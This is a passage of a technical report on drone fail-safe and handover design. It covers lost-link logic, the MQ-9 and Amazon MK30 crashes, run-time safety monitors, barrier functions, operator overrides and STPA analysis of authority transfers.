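| Land | a local position estimate and clear ground | there may be a road or a roof below |
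| Descend without position | control of tilt and thrust | the wind carries the drone away |
| End the flight | a way to stop the motors, and ideally a parachute | the drone falls on whoever is below |

If the position estimate becomes invalid while the software is flying, or when the operator's controls have failed too, PX4 tries to return. If it cannot return, it tries to land, and if it cannot land, it descends without any position estimate.

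Returning home is the usual choice, but the standard return needs adapting for the power line. It normally begins with a climb, and a drone climbing beside a pylon can hit a crossarm. The drone should first retrace its last few metres to move away from the structure. It should then follow the line home, because the shortest route would leave the corridor wherever the line bends. It should also stay within the company's operational volume, which is 60 metres high. A return at 80 metres would take the drone outside that volume and count as a loss of control.

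### When the link comes back

The MQ-9 that crashed at Kanoya in August 2023 was in more danger after its link recovered than while the link was down. The link failed three seconds after touchdown, and the lost-link logic applied full power to take off again. According to the U.S. Air Force report, this logic is meant to move the aircraft away from the ground, people and buildings, regain the link and fly to a recovery location if necessary. The aircraft would have climbed to a set altitude on a set heading and then flown an emergency route, but the link recovered just after take-off.

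On the MQ-9, regaining the link cancels all lost-link logic. If the pilot was flying manually before the outage, the aircraft immediately follows the ground station controls again, and at Kanoya the throttle there was set to idle. A much longer outage would probably have been safer, because the aircraft would have gained height first. The pilot had planned an automatic landing but took over because the aircraft was too high on its approach. The report's description of the logic implies that the idle setting would not have taken effect after an outage during an automatic landing.

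Besides the lost link and the pilot's error, the board blamed the sensor operator, who works the camera and should have checked the pilot's throttle and pitch settings. It also listed three contributing factors: poor conditions for the link, an overlooked warning, and the pilot pulling up too steeply after the stall began. It did not list the automatic transfer of authority, although by its own account that transfer caused the stall.

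A loud beep, a red message and a switch from daylight to infrared video warned the crew. Recordings indicate that they realised the aircraft was going around but not that the lost-link logic was flying it. They had also had link problems every day of the deployment. The day before the accident, maintenance records included a note that an antenna was turning too slowly and causing lost links. After the crash, the manufacturer found a damaged connector on an antenna cable that technicians had fitted ten days earlier. The aircraft and its ground antenna had passed their checks even though the link was failing every day, so the checks were too weak. A company that counts lost links per flight, and grounds a drone when the number rises, would catch such a fault sooner.

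Other systems treat a recovered link differently.

| System | What happens when the link returns |
|---|---|
| MQ-9, manual flight before the outage | the pilot's present lever positions take effect |
| ArduPilot, short outage | the previous mode resumes |
| ArduPilot, long outage | the flight home continues until the operator selects another mode |
| PX4-based drone kit | the fallback is cancelled |

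NXP, which publishes the kit's instructions, warns users not to hold the drone while a fallback is active, because the motors might start again when the link returns. ArduPilot's rule for long outages is the safest of the four, but if the operator moves the mode switch while the link is down, the aircraft enters the newly selected mode as soon as the link recovers. An anxious operator who tries several modes during an outage may forget which one they selected last.

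The software should therefore ignore selections made during the outage, in addition to following the rule from Kanoya that a returning link only lets the pilot ask for control. Software can safely resume its own mission after a short outage, since it has no stale lever positions to impose and nobody has to be ready to take over. These rules delay an operator who needs control immediately by a second or two, but the delay matters little on a multirotor drone with an emergency command that stops it before giving the operator control.

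### When two failures overlap

PX4 ranks its responses to failures by severity, from a warning through hold, return and land to stopping the motors and ending the flight. When two failures trigger different responses, it uses the more severe one. For example, if a user has set the drone to return when it loses the hand-held controller and to land when it loses the ground station, it lands when it loses both.

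This rule always selects a single action, but the most severe action is not always the safest. If the battery is weak, landing at once is better than trying to get home when the drone is over a field, but over a motorway it may be the worst option other than falling. The company can reduce the problem by setting different actions for different stretches of the route, as long as the software has the drone's position.

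ArduPilot's documentation describes how losing the radio signal can cancel an emergency landing, which could destroy the aircraft. Some radio receivers output preset stick and mode positions when they lose the signal, and a user can configure the autopilot to accept these as valid. Suppose a winged drone with lifting rotors is far from home with a low battery, and its software has begun an emergency vertical landing. If the drone then flies out of radio range, the receiver's preset mode replaces the landing, for instance with a return flight that the battery cannot complete. As at Kanoya, the aircraft follows a setting that nobody chose for the current situation. A receiver should therefore output nothing when it has no signal, as ArduPilot recommends.

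Overlaps happen more often than they may seem to. If two failures occur independently at rates λ₁ and λ₂ per hour and last τ₁ and τ₂ hours, then approximately

overlaps per hour = λ₁ λ₂ (τ₁ + τ₂)

If the inspection drone loses its radio link once an hour and satellite positioning once in 100 hours, for a minute each time, the two losses would overlap about once in 3,000 flight hours. That is nearly once a year for the company, which flies 2,500 hours a year. SAIL IV allows one loss of control in 10,000 hours from all causes, so the company would exceed that limit if every overlap led to a loss of control.

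The true rate may be much higher because failures of the command link and satellite positioning are not independent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes how interference can disrupt either one. Both depend on radio signals, so one source of interference may affect both, and a hill or building can block both. The company should treat their combined loss as a single failure with its own fallback.

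### Losing something other than the link

**Satellite positioning.** Without satellite positioning, a drone can estimate its movement from its own sensors for a short time, but the error grows quickly. If the estimated tilt is wrong by 0.3 degrees, the software misjudges horizontal acceleration by b = 0.05 m/s², and the position error after t seconds is

error = ½ b t²

The error reaches the 1.5-metre distance to the conductor after about 8 seconds and the 60-metre width of the contingency volume after 49. A camera that tracks the ground slows this growth considerably. After 20 seconds without a satellite signal, ArduPilot's software for winged aircraft starts dead reckoning, estimating position from speed, heading and time. If its estimate of the wind is off by 2 m/s, an eight-minute flight home ends almost a kilometre from the target. That may be close enough to regain a radio link, but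 the aircraft would have left a 60-metre contingency volume after 30 seconds.

When a multirotor in position hold loses its position estimate, PX4 switches to direct stick control but still holds the height. An operator flying beside the pylon should then use the live picture to back away and land in a field they can see.

If the radio link has also failed, the drone has to descend without a position fix. Descending from 30 metres at 1 m/s takes 30 seconds, in which a 5 m/s wind could carry the drone 150 metres, past both the 60-metre contingency volume and the 60-metre ground risk buffer. At 3 m/s it would drift at most 50 metres, so the slower descent is more dangerous here, at least for people outside the buffer.

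A second satellite receiver helps to detect wrong positions as well as missing ones. PX4 can require two receivers and react in flight if their horizontal positions differ by more than a set limit, 5 metres by default, for two seconds. A disagreement shows that one of the receivers is wrong but not which one. The 5-metre default is more than three times the drone's distance from the conductor, so the company would need a much tighter limit for close work and would have to accept more false alarms.

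**Obstacle sensing.** A drone with weaker obstacle sensing can often keep flying if it slows down enough to stop within the range at which it can detect an obstacle. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it can fly at up to 19 m/s with a range of 40 metres, but only 9 m/s if fog cuts the range to 10 metres. With no sensing at all, the drone should leave the pylon along the path it has just flown, which was clear a moment ago. The surveyed transit route is the next safest place, but it may contain obstacles that appeared after the survey. In October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the boom of the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, as described in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The first drone's last reported altitude was close to its planned height of 200 feet.

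PX4 can detect a failed motor by comparing the electric current it draws with the current expected for its command. It then treats the motor as failed for the rest of the flight, because the response may stop the motor and make its readings look normal again. The failure detector's in-flight responses are off by default, so users have to enable them.

Whether a drone can keep flying after a motor fails depends on its spare thrust. Suppose a drone with six motors can produce twice its weight in thrust. If one motor fails and the software stops the opposite one to keep the drone balanced, the remaining four produce 1.33 times the weight, which is enough to hover and steer gently. If a heavier camera reduces total thrust to 1.5 times the weight, those four can just support the drone, with no thrust left to counter a gust. A drone with four motors has no spare motor and at best comes down spinning.

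Two accidents with Amazon's six-propeller MK30 suggest that a drone's ability to land safely after a collision depends heavily on the damage. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, one clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery and damaged its propellers, but still made a controlled emergency landing. A year later, in Huntington Woods, Michigan, another hit a fibre-optic cable, also while climbing away from a delivery. It lost a propeller, wobbled and came down on a neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating, as is the NTSB, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. Until they report, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the missing propeller, the entanglement in power lines described in the FAA's preliminary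 report, or the software prevented a safe landing.

An operator may fall ill, leave the desk or become absorbed in another drone while the link still works. The software cannot detect this from the signal. ArduPilot's ground-station failsafe, for example, checks for regular "heartbeat" messages, which the station's computer sends whether or not anyone is sitting at it. The company could have the software ask for a response before each critical step and treat no response as the loss of the operator. As a backstop, PX4 can send the drone home after a maximum flight time. If someone notices the problem, a second operator can take over because the link still works, which makes this the easiest of the failures to recover from.

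Applied to the inspection flight, this reasoning gives the following permitted modes. "Yes" means that the mode is still usable with care.

| What fails | Direct stick control | Position hold | Waypoint flight | Fallback beside the pylon | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | no | no | yes | back away, hold, then follow the line home | until the battery just covers the return |
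| Satellite positioning | yes, with live video | only with a camera that tracks the ground | no | operator backs away and lands in sight of the camera | about 8 seconds near the wires |
| Link and positioning | no | no | no | back away briefly, then descend fast | seconds |
| Obstacle sensing | only away from the wires | only away from the wires | yes, on the surveyed route | retrace the path, then go home | the rest of the battery |
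| One motor of six | no | yes, slowly | only to a nearby landing place | back away and land at the nearest clear spot | a few minutes at most |
| One motor of four | no | no | no | parachute, if there is enough height | seconds |
| Operator | no | no | yes | hold, alert a second operator, then go home | until the battery just covers the return |

### When the automatic response is the hazard

Automatic safety actions can be dangerous if they start at the wrong time. ArduPilot's documentation warns that its ground-station failsafe could start the motor of a plane standing on the ground. Stopping the motors in flight, as if the drone had already landed, can do far more damage, as happened at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon.

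On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones cut power to their propellers within four minutes of each other, one at 217 feet and the other at 183, because their software had wrongly registered a landing. An object dropped from 217 feet falls for about 3.7 seconds, which would have been too little time for an operator to rescue the drone. According to the NTSB record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the probable cause of one of the crashes was a wrong altitude indication after a recent software update, which led to the loss of power.

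Sources disagree about the role of the weather. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, blamed rain and said the update had made the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, easier for rain to confuse. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, and the probable cause does not mention rain either. The better-supported conclusion is that the update produced wrong height readings, whatever set off the errors.

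Bloomberg also reported that the previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that the ground pushed in at touchdown. The MK27's software registered a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed, so a faulty lidar alone could not have stopped the motors. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three anonymous people familiar with the drone said the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that one system would have prevented an accident with another. It said that it now combines several sensor inputs so that a single wrong lidar reading cannot cause a crash.

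Nobody can prove that the switches would have saved these two aircraft, but the case for an independent check is strong regardless. A drone descending at 2 m/s takes 33 seconds to come down from 217 feet, so software could refuse to register a landing within seconds of a 200-foot height reading, without any additional sensor. In general, the more harm an action does when it starts by mistake, the more independent evidence the software should require before starting it. One doubtful signal can be enough to start hovering, but stopping the motors in flight should require at least two signals that cannot fail for the same reason.

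Two months later, Amazon lost an MK30 drone while testing its "safe contingent landing", a fallback for unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic and some system failures. The drone switches to vertical flight and uses its sensors to find a clear place to land. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), on 21 February 2025 the testers placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was a failure to keep clear of the obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

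The descent avoided the problem above the drone but created another below it. During an avoidance manoeuvre, a drone therefore has to check the space it is moving into, and stopping in place may be best if neither direction is clear. The report does not explain why the drone climbed after landing, but a drone that has hit something and come to rest should keep its motors off until a person has inspected it.

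### Predictable behaviour and notice to others

Operators can work with a fallback only if they know what it will do. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for aviation safety, published an account of an accident involving an emergency service's DJI Matrice 210 alongside a US Air Force report. It identified the pilot's understanding of the order in which the control logic acts as a theme common to both, and expected to see it again. The Kanoya crew also had difficulty understanding this order.

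Such understanding can be hard to acquire with PX4, because its response to a failure depends on dozens of settings, the flight mode and which other failures are present. One option, intended for operators with several drones, makes a drone that loses manual control switch to hold without the usual failsafe alarm. This spares the operator many alarms, but Roos and colleagues wanted a clear signal for this kind of mode change. Crews can use PX4's simulation of its failsafe logic to try out combinations of failures before they encounter them in flight.

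Predictability can conflict with choosing the best response. *Enhancing UAV survivability through real-time stall detection and parachute assisted recovery* proposes software that selects a recovery method according to altitude and the type of loss of control, instead of always triggering the same failsafe. Altitude matters because a falling drone loses about 11 metres if its parachute takes 1.5 seconds to open. But if the choice depends on many variables, the operator cannot predict it. A reasonable compromise is to let the response depend on only a few quantities that the operator can see, such as height and phase of flight. Before take-off, the operator should be able to say where the drone will be one minute after losing its link in each phase.

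Pilots of other aircraft need the same information, since they cannot contact a drone without a link to find out where it will go. The company should give the drone's lost-link route, heights and waiting places to any air traffic control and to other users of the same low airspace, such as helicopter crews inspecting the same line. During the outage, the drone should keep broadcasting its position. PX4 can make the drone return or land if Remote ID, the equipment that broadcasts its identity and position, fails, but does not do so by default. Large drones with transponders can send the code 7400, which tells US controllers that the link is lost. Changing the fallback in mid-flight would make the advance notice useless, so the drone should keep to the announced route unless something more urgent, such as a nearly empty battery, forces it to land.

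When a drone disappears for no known reason, the fleet management software should also immediately hold back or reroute the company's other drones heading for the same place, and stop launching drones with the same software until the cause is known. In Tolleson, the second MK30 hit the crane while its operator was still investigating the first impact, and at Pendleton the second crash came four minutes after the first.

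## Automatic limits on human and software commands

Lost-link logic responds to failures in the system, but a controller can also steer a working drone into a wire. To prevent this, engineers add a run-time monitor, a simple, well-verified program that tracks the aircraft in flight and switches to a fallback before the aircraft breaks a limit. The monitor works the same way whether the dangerous command comes from a tired operator or from faulty software.

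Aviation safety methods have mostly relied on automation to hand control to a human when something is wrong, according to *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA. But a remote drone operator may need 12 seconds to respond, so the software often has to act first.

### One complex controller and one simple one

The standard design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple backup controller computes its own commands. A monitor compares the aircraft's position, speed and other readings with the limits, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the aircraft. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes how engineers certify the backup and the switching logic in advance, but not the complex controller.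 On the inspection flight, the complex controller is the mission software during the transit and the operator at the pylon. The backup brakes the drone to a hover.

With this design, the company can install new route-planning software every month without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that designers still need some confidence in the complex controller. If the planner headed for the boundary every minute, the monitor would keep the drone safe, but the company would get no inspections done.

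The standards body ASTM International has published F3269, the first standard for using this method on drones. It provides for several backups side by side, such as one that avoids other aircraft and one that avoids the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second edition also allows designs that adjust a command instead of switching controllers. Some monitors only raise an alert. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal.

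Simplex normally requires proof that the backup is safe, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during flight. In such designs, software simulates each manoeuvre the backup proposes and stores the latest one that ends safely. If the next proposal fails the check, the aircraft flies the stored manoeuvre. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

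### The last safe moment

The monitor should switch to the fallback at the last moment when the fallback can still keep the drone within its limits, because switching earlier can disrupt the inspection and switching later could let the drone crash.

The monitor has to intervene well before the drone reaches the limit. A drone 10 metres inside a boundary is obeying the limit, but if it is flying towards the boundary at 15 m/s, it cannot stop in time, because it needs 22.5 metres to brake. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that obey the limit now from the smaller set of states from which the aircraft can keep obeying it. The monitor keeps the aircraft within the smaller set.

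For a straight boundary, this edge follows from the stopping distance, with one correction. In the fraction of a second before the brakes act, a faulty controller may still be accelerating the drone. Let x be the distance to the boundary, v the speed towards it, t the delay, and a the drone's greatest acceleration, forwards or backwards. The monitor has to switch as soon as

x ≤ v t + ½ a t² + (v + a t)² / (2a)

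At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and an acceleration of 5 m/s², the right-hand side is 28.7 metres. Adding the 7 metres that EASA's worked example allows for position and map errors brings the total to 35.7 metres. The contingency volume is 60 metres wide, so the drone can fly 24.3 metres beyond its planned corridor before the monitor brakes. That takes at most 1.6 seconds, which is too little time for an operator who has to look up before responding.

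A pylon with crossarms is too complicated for a formula like this, so the monitor can run a short simulation many times a second. In each simulation, the drone executes the current command for one more step and then starts the fallback. If the simulated path stays clear of every limit and ends in a safe state, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, it starts the fallback immediately. Long simulations are less reliable because small errors in the readings and the model grow along the path.

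For its final safe state, a multirotor can hover, but a winged drone has to circle. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of 40 metres, so a winged drone needs at least that much room to turn away from the boundary. Neither aircraft can hold its safe state for long, so the monitor must also apply the same battery rule as the lost-link logic.

### Braking gradually with barrier functions

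Switching at the last moment means braking at full strength. Barrier functions offer a gentler method, which limits commands more tightly as the aircraft gets closer to the limit. If h is the margin to the limit, every command has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The constant α sets how quickly the margin h may shrink. The allowed rate is high far from the limit, where h is large, and falls to zero at the limit, where h is zero. A margin that starts positive can at worst decay as e^(−αt), so it never reaches zero.

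The simplest choice is to make h the distance to the boundary, x. The condition becomes v ≤ αx, which limits speed in proportion to distance. With α = 1 per second, the drone may fly at up to 10 m/s when it is 10 metres from the boundary. But staying at this limit as the drone approaches requires braking at αv. At 15 m/s, that is 15 m/s², three times what the drone can do. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports a similar problem for a quadrotor flying among obstacles, where no command satisfies the constraints when too little acceleration is available.

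The solution for a straight boundary is to subtract the braking distance from the margin:

h = x − v² / (2a)

If u is the acceleration towards the boundary, then dh/dt = −v − v u / a, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a (α h / v − 1)

Full braking (u = −a) always satisfies this condition, as long as the drone can brake at rate a. The table shows the limit with α = 1 per second for a drone flying towards the boundary at 15 m/s.

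| Distance to boundary | Margin h | What the software permits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 37.5 m | any command |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | steady speed, no acceleration |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 22.5 m | 0 m | full braking at 5 m/s² |

Within these limits, the software executes the command closest to the one the controller gave. It does not change commands that move the drone along the boundary or away from it. At 5 m/s, the limit would start restricting the drone 7.5 metres from the boundary instead of 37.5 metres, so an operator flying slowly would hardly notice it.

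Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, tested a method that needs less computing, with a human pilot flying. Software simulates the fallback from the drone's present state, takes the smallest margin h along the simulated path, and mixes the two commands:

u = λ u_pilot + (1 − λ) u_fallback, with λ = 1 − e^(−βh)

The pilot has control far from the limit, where λ is close to 1, and λ falls to zero at the limit, where the fallback has control. The constant β sets how late this change happens. A 10-gram onboard microcontroller did all the calculations. In real flights, the software kept the drone inside a geofence at speeds above 100 km/h.

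The team acknowledges that mixing also weakens movement along a limit when the drone is near it. This hardly matters at the edge of an open corridor, but beside a power line the operator has to move along the conductor at a constant distance, so the barrier condition is the better choice there.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also tested the method on a much larger aircraft, a modified F-16 with a pilot on board. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft always stayed within its limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot's attempts were a hard test of how the software handles commands, but they did not test how it handles false sensor readings.

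### Flight envelopes and geofences

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, tilts and loads in which it stays controllable. Envelope protection keeps the aircraft inside that range, and it might have saved several of the MQ-9s that crashed after handovers. For example, software could have blocked reverse thrust at 14,000 feet or kept the engine from going to idle just after take-off.

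A multirotor mainly needs a limit on tilt, because tilting uses thrust that would otherwise hold the drone up. Braking at 5 m/s² takes a tilt of 27 degrees and thrust of 1.12 times the drone's weight. After a motor failure, the six-motor drone from the earlier example can still produce thrust of 1.33 times its weight, so it can brake that hard. With the heavier camera, its remaining thrust only just equals its weight, so it cannot brake without sinking. The monitor therefore has to recalculate the last safe moment to switch after every failure, because it will switch too late if it keeps using the healthy drone's braking figure.

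A geofence limits the drone's position. If it fails to stop the drone, a separate system can end the flight, for instance by cutting the motors. In a proposal reproduced in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01*, EASA calls flight termination an emergency measure and warns designers not to assume that the drone will then crash inside the operational volume. If the inspection drone's motors stop at a height of 60 metres and a speed of 15 m/s, it falls for 3.5 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, lands up to 52 metres away, inside the 60-metre ground risk buffer. At its top speed of 25 m/s it could land 87 metres away, so the termination system has to act earlier when the drone is flying fast.

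### Commands as requests

Software can also check a command before the drone executes it, which is useful when the command is uncertain. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for commands given by voice, gesture or on-screen button. The drone treats a command such as "go right" as a request for a small movement, for example at most 1 metre sideways or half a metre up or down, at limited speed. It faces the operator, so "right" always means the operator's right.

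The software first interprets the request and estimates how likely the interpretation is to be correct. If that likelihood is below a set threshold, the software does not act on the request. Otherwise it predicts the drone's path and compares it with the terrain, the positions of other drones and the speed limits. If the path is unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe, or rejects the request if no safe path exists. During the movement, a monitor keeps checking the limits and makes the drone hover if it is about to break one. Suppose a conductor is 1.5 metres from the drone, towards the operator's left, and the company requires a clearance of 1 metre. The software would shorten a 1-metre "go left" command to half a metre and reject a repeat of it.

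The prototype needs two changes before anyone uses it beside a power line. The drone has to stay within a set distance, such as 5 metres, of an anchor point, but every new command moves the anchor. Ten 1-metre requests in the same direction would take the drone 10 metres away without reaching the limit. The anchor should stay fixed until the operator deliberately moves it. The speech recogniser also discards any phrase it cannot match to its list. It can safely ignore an unclear "go left", but the software should act on a possible "stop".

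There is little evidence so far. Nelson and colleagues tested a prototype in the laboratory with a simple simulated drone. The software stopped or limited the drone's movement when they put obstacles in its way. A general-purpose AI model recognised the gestures at close range in ideal conditions. The tests did not include wind, satellite drift or link delay, and the team gives no error rates.

Joystick control is planned but not yet implemented. A joystick sends a continuous stream of commands, so planning a separate manoeuvre for each one would be awkward. The barrier condition suits joysticks better because it adjusts each command as it arrives.

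### Three pilots and three beginners

Software can also deal with a failure without waiting for a command. *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026) describes an FAA-sponsored simulator study that compared two levels of automation on a remotely piloted electric aircraft. The aircraft takes off vertically, cruises on wings and weighs about as much as a small helicopter.

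Three licensed pilots, with about 315, 4,000 and 7,600 flight hours, used controls modelled on those of the F-35B fighter, with an autopilot and a conventional display. None had experience with vertical take-off. Three people who had never flown, even in a simulator, used EZ-Fly. Its steering wheel, speed wheel and small joystick set the flight path directly, and its software works out the tilt and power. EZ-Fly also responds to system failures automatically.

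| Event | Three pilots | Three beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cooling fails | none reached the landing site | all reached it |
| A battery pack fails | all returned safely | all returned safely |
| Another aircraft is on the runway | two noticed it on the approach, one only when flying over it | all noticed it |

Martos and Duerksen concluded that the beginners flew more safely and precisely than the pilots. For the cooling failure, this result reflects the software more than the people, because EZ-Fly chose and flew the emergency route, leaving the beginners almost nothing to do. The pilots saw a yellow temperature warning, waited to see whether the temperature would improve, and took longer to turn back than the 30 seconds the researchers had allowed for a reaction. At 70°C the system shut down the rotors to prevent a fire, which the pilots had not fully expected.

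The display probably explains much of the pilots' failure. It did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the warning turned red only when it was too late to land. Two of the pilots had long experience with airliners, where a yellow warning does not call for immediate action. When the battery pack later failed, the message was red, and all three turned back at once and landed safely. They may also have learned from the first failure not to wait.

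Six people are too few to show much. If three of the six had been bound to fail whatever they flew, there was a 1 in 20 chance that all three would be pilots. Three successes out of three are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with software that succeeds only 37% of the time. That calculation assumes the three flights were independent, although the same software flew the same emergency in the same simulator. Because no pilot used EZ-Fly and no beginner used the other system, the study cannot separate the effect of experience from that of automation. All three pilots failed the hand calculation of weight and balance, but their results cannot be compared with the beginners' because EZ-Fly did the calculation for the beginners.

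One beginner broke off a landing approach after seeing an aircraft on the runway, so even the more automated system benefited from a person watching. Martos and Duerksen recommend that a person see the landing area and approve every landing at a height of about 50 feet, because databases and sensors may miss a hazard.

### When software overrules the person

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to show what a monitor can do. Overruling an alert operator is harder to justify than overruling an unconscious one, because the software may be wrong.

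Some safety systems only warn the pilot. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a monitor that learns from simulated flights to predict short-term risk and warns a test pilot early enough to abort the manoeuvre. A pilot on board with both hands on the controls can act on such a warning, but a remote pilot usually responds too slowly. On a drone, warnings alone are therefore enough only for problems that develop slowly, such as a draining battery.

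**False alarms.** If the company's drones get into real danger once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100, operators would see 25 false interventions and two or three real ones in a year of 2,500 hours. They would learn to distrust the monitor. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

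Beside the pylon, the drone needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 m/s under the switching rule. But if the monitor has to allow for a satellite-position error of 3 metres, it will intervene constantly when the conductor is 1.5 metres away. The drone therefore needs a sensor that measures the distance to the conductor directly.

A wrong sensor reading can make the monitor itself dangerous. If the satellite position is off by 40 metres, the monitor may brake for a boundary that is not there, or push the drone towards the wires. Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

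Software can catch missing signals and impossible values, such as a 40-metre jump in a tenth of a second, which would mean a speed of 400 m/s. A slow drift passes this check, so the monitor needs a second source, such as a camera that tracks the ground. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) puts the last line of defence outside the digital system. This protects against software errors, but both systems would still respond wrongly to a false reading that feeds them both. The operator must be told whenever the monitor stops working, because they may be relying on it.

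**Repeated switching.** If the monitor returns control as soon as the drone is back within its limits, a faulty controller can steer it toward the boundary again, and control may alternate between that controller and the fallback many times a minute. Each switch is a handover, so at ten switches a minute, the illustrative budget of 10⁻⁵ handover failures per hour allows only 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ failures per switch. The usual remedy is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. For the inspection flight, the condition could be that the drone is back in its corridor and the operator has accepted control. Barrier functions largely avoid the problem because they adjust commands smoothly instead of switching.

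Suppose a helicopter appears in the corridor and the drone can avoid it only by climbing through the 60-metre ceiling. This would count as a loss of control under SORA, but enforcing the ceiling without exception would keep the drone in the helicopter's path. The software must therefore put avoiding aircraft ahead of staying inside the fence. Hobbs and colleagues describe a network of separate monitors that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, even if this means crossing a fence. A single integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

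The operator also needs a way to override the monitor. Auto GCAS lets pilots interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off, and the off switch increased their trust in it. The argument for a complete off switch is weaker for drones, because turning off the protection endangers people underneath, while a fighter pilot mainly risks his or her own life. An operator in a hurry, like the pilot at Nogales, is also the most likely to press the switch at the wrong moment. A narrower override would raise one limit by a fixed amount for a short time, for example the ceiling by 40 metres for 30 seconds, and then expire.

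A monitor that waits until the last safe moment to act has no time to ask the operator for consent. The software should therefore stop the drone at a geofence first, then let the operator decide while it hovers. If the operator sees a danger that the software has missed, one deliberate press should override the stop immediately, without a confirmation question.

The drone should log every intervention and override, together with the sensor readings, the command the controller sent and the one the drone executed. The company can then count false alarms and adjust the thresholds. If operators override the same limit every week, it is probably set wrong, and the company should reassess the risk and change the limit before overriding becomes a habit.

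## Verifying the switches between modes

A company needs evidence that its drone's handovers work before routine flights begin, when it has no logs from those flights to check. Suppose it requires that exactly one controller has authority over its inspection drone at all times, and that a failed handover ends in a fallback. Engineers can search the design on paper for ways to break this requirement, prove that a model of the software meets it, inject failures into simulated and real flights, and count the handovers that succeed.

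European drone rules largely leave the choice of method to the designer. Aniculaesei contrasts this with airliner software, for which the DO-178C standard sets out how to develop and verify the code, and a supplement lets formal proofs replace some of the testing. Drone designers have no comparable standard.

### Looking for unsafe transfers on paper

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part has broken. The analyst draws a diagram of who commands what, then asks of each command when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too early or too late. For the command that transfers authority from the mission software to the operator, the answers might be:

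| The transfer is | Unsafe when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Given | the operator's controls would command something dangerous | the throttle lever stands at idle just after take-off |
| Withheld | the operator has seen a danger that the software has missed | the drone ignores the mode switch as it flies towards a crane |
| Mistimed | the operator is not ready, or the danger has already arrived | the operator receives the drone before reading the display |
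| Ended too early or too late | the operator is still steering, or has stopped | the software resumes its route while the operator is backing away from a wire |

The analyst then works out how each case could happen and writes a rule to prevent it. For the first row, that rule is the matching check that would have saved the aircraft at Nogales.

Conventional failure analysis similarly examines whether a system performs a function when it should not, fails to perform it when it should, or performs it wrongly, according to Patchett and colleagues. They warn that this reveals little about decisions that software now makes in place of a pilot. STPA suits handovers better because it includes accidents in which every part works as designed. At Kanoya, for example, the software responded to the pilot's lever as its designers intended once the link had returned.

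The second row of the table shows a gap in the company's requirement. A drone that ignores its operator still meets the requirement, because it has exactly one controller, even though it is the wrong one. The company should therefore also require the drone to answer every takeover request within one second, either by transferring authority or by telling the operator why it has refused.

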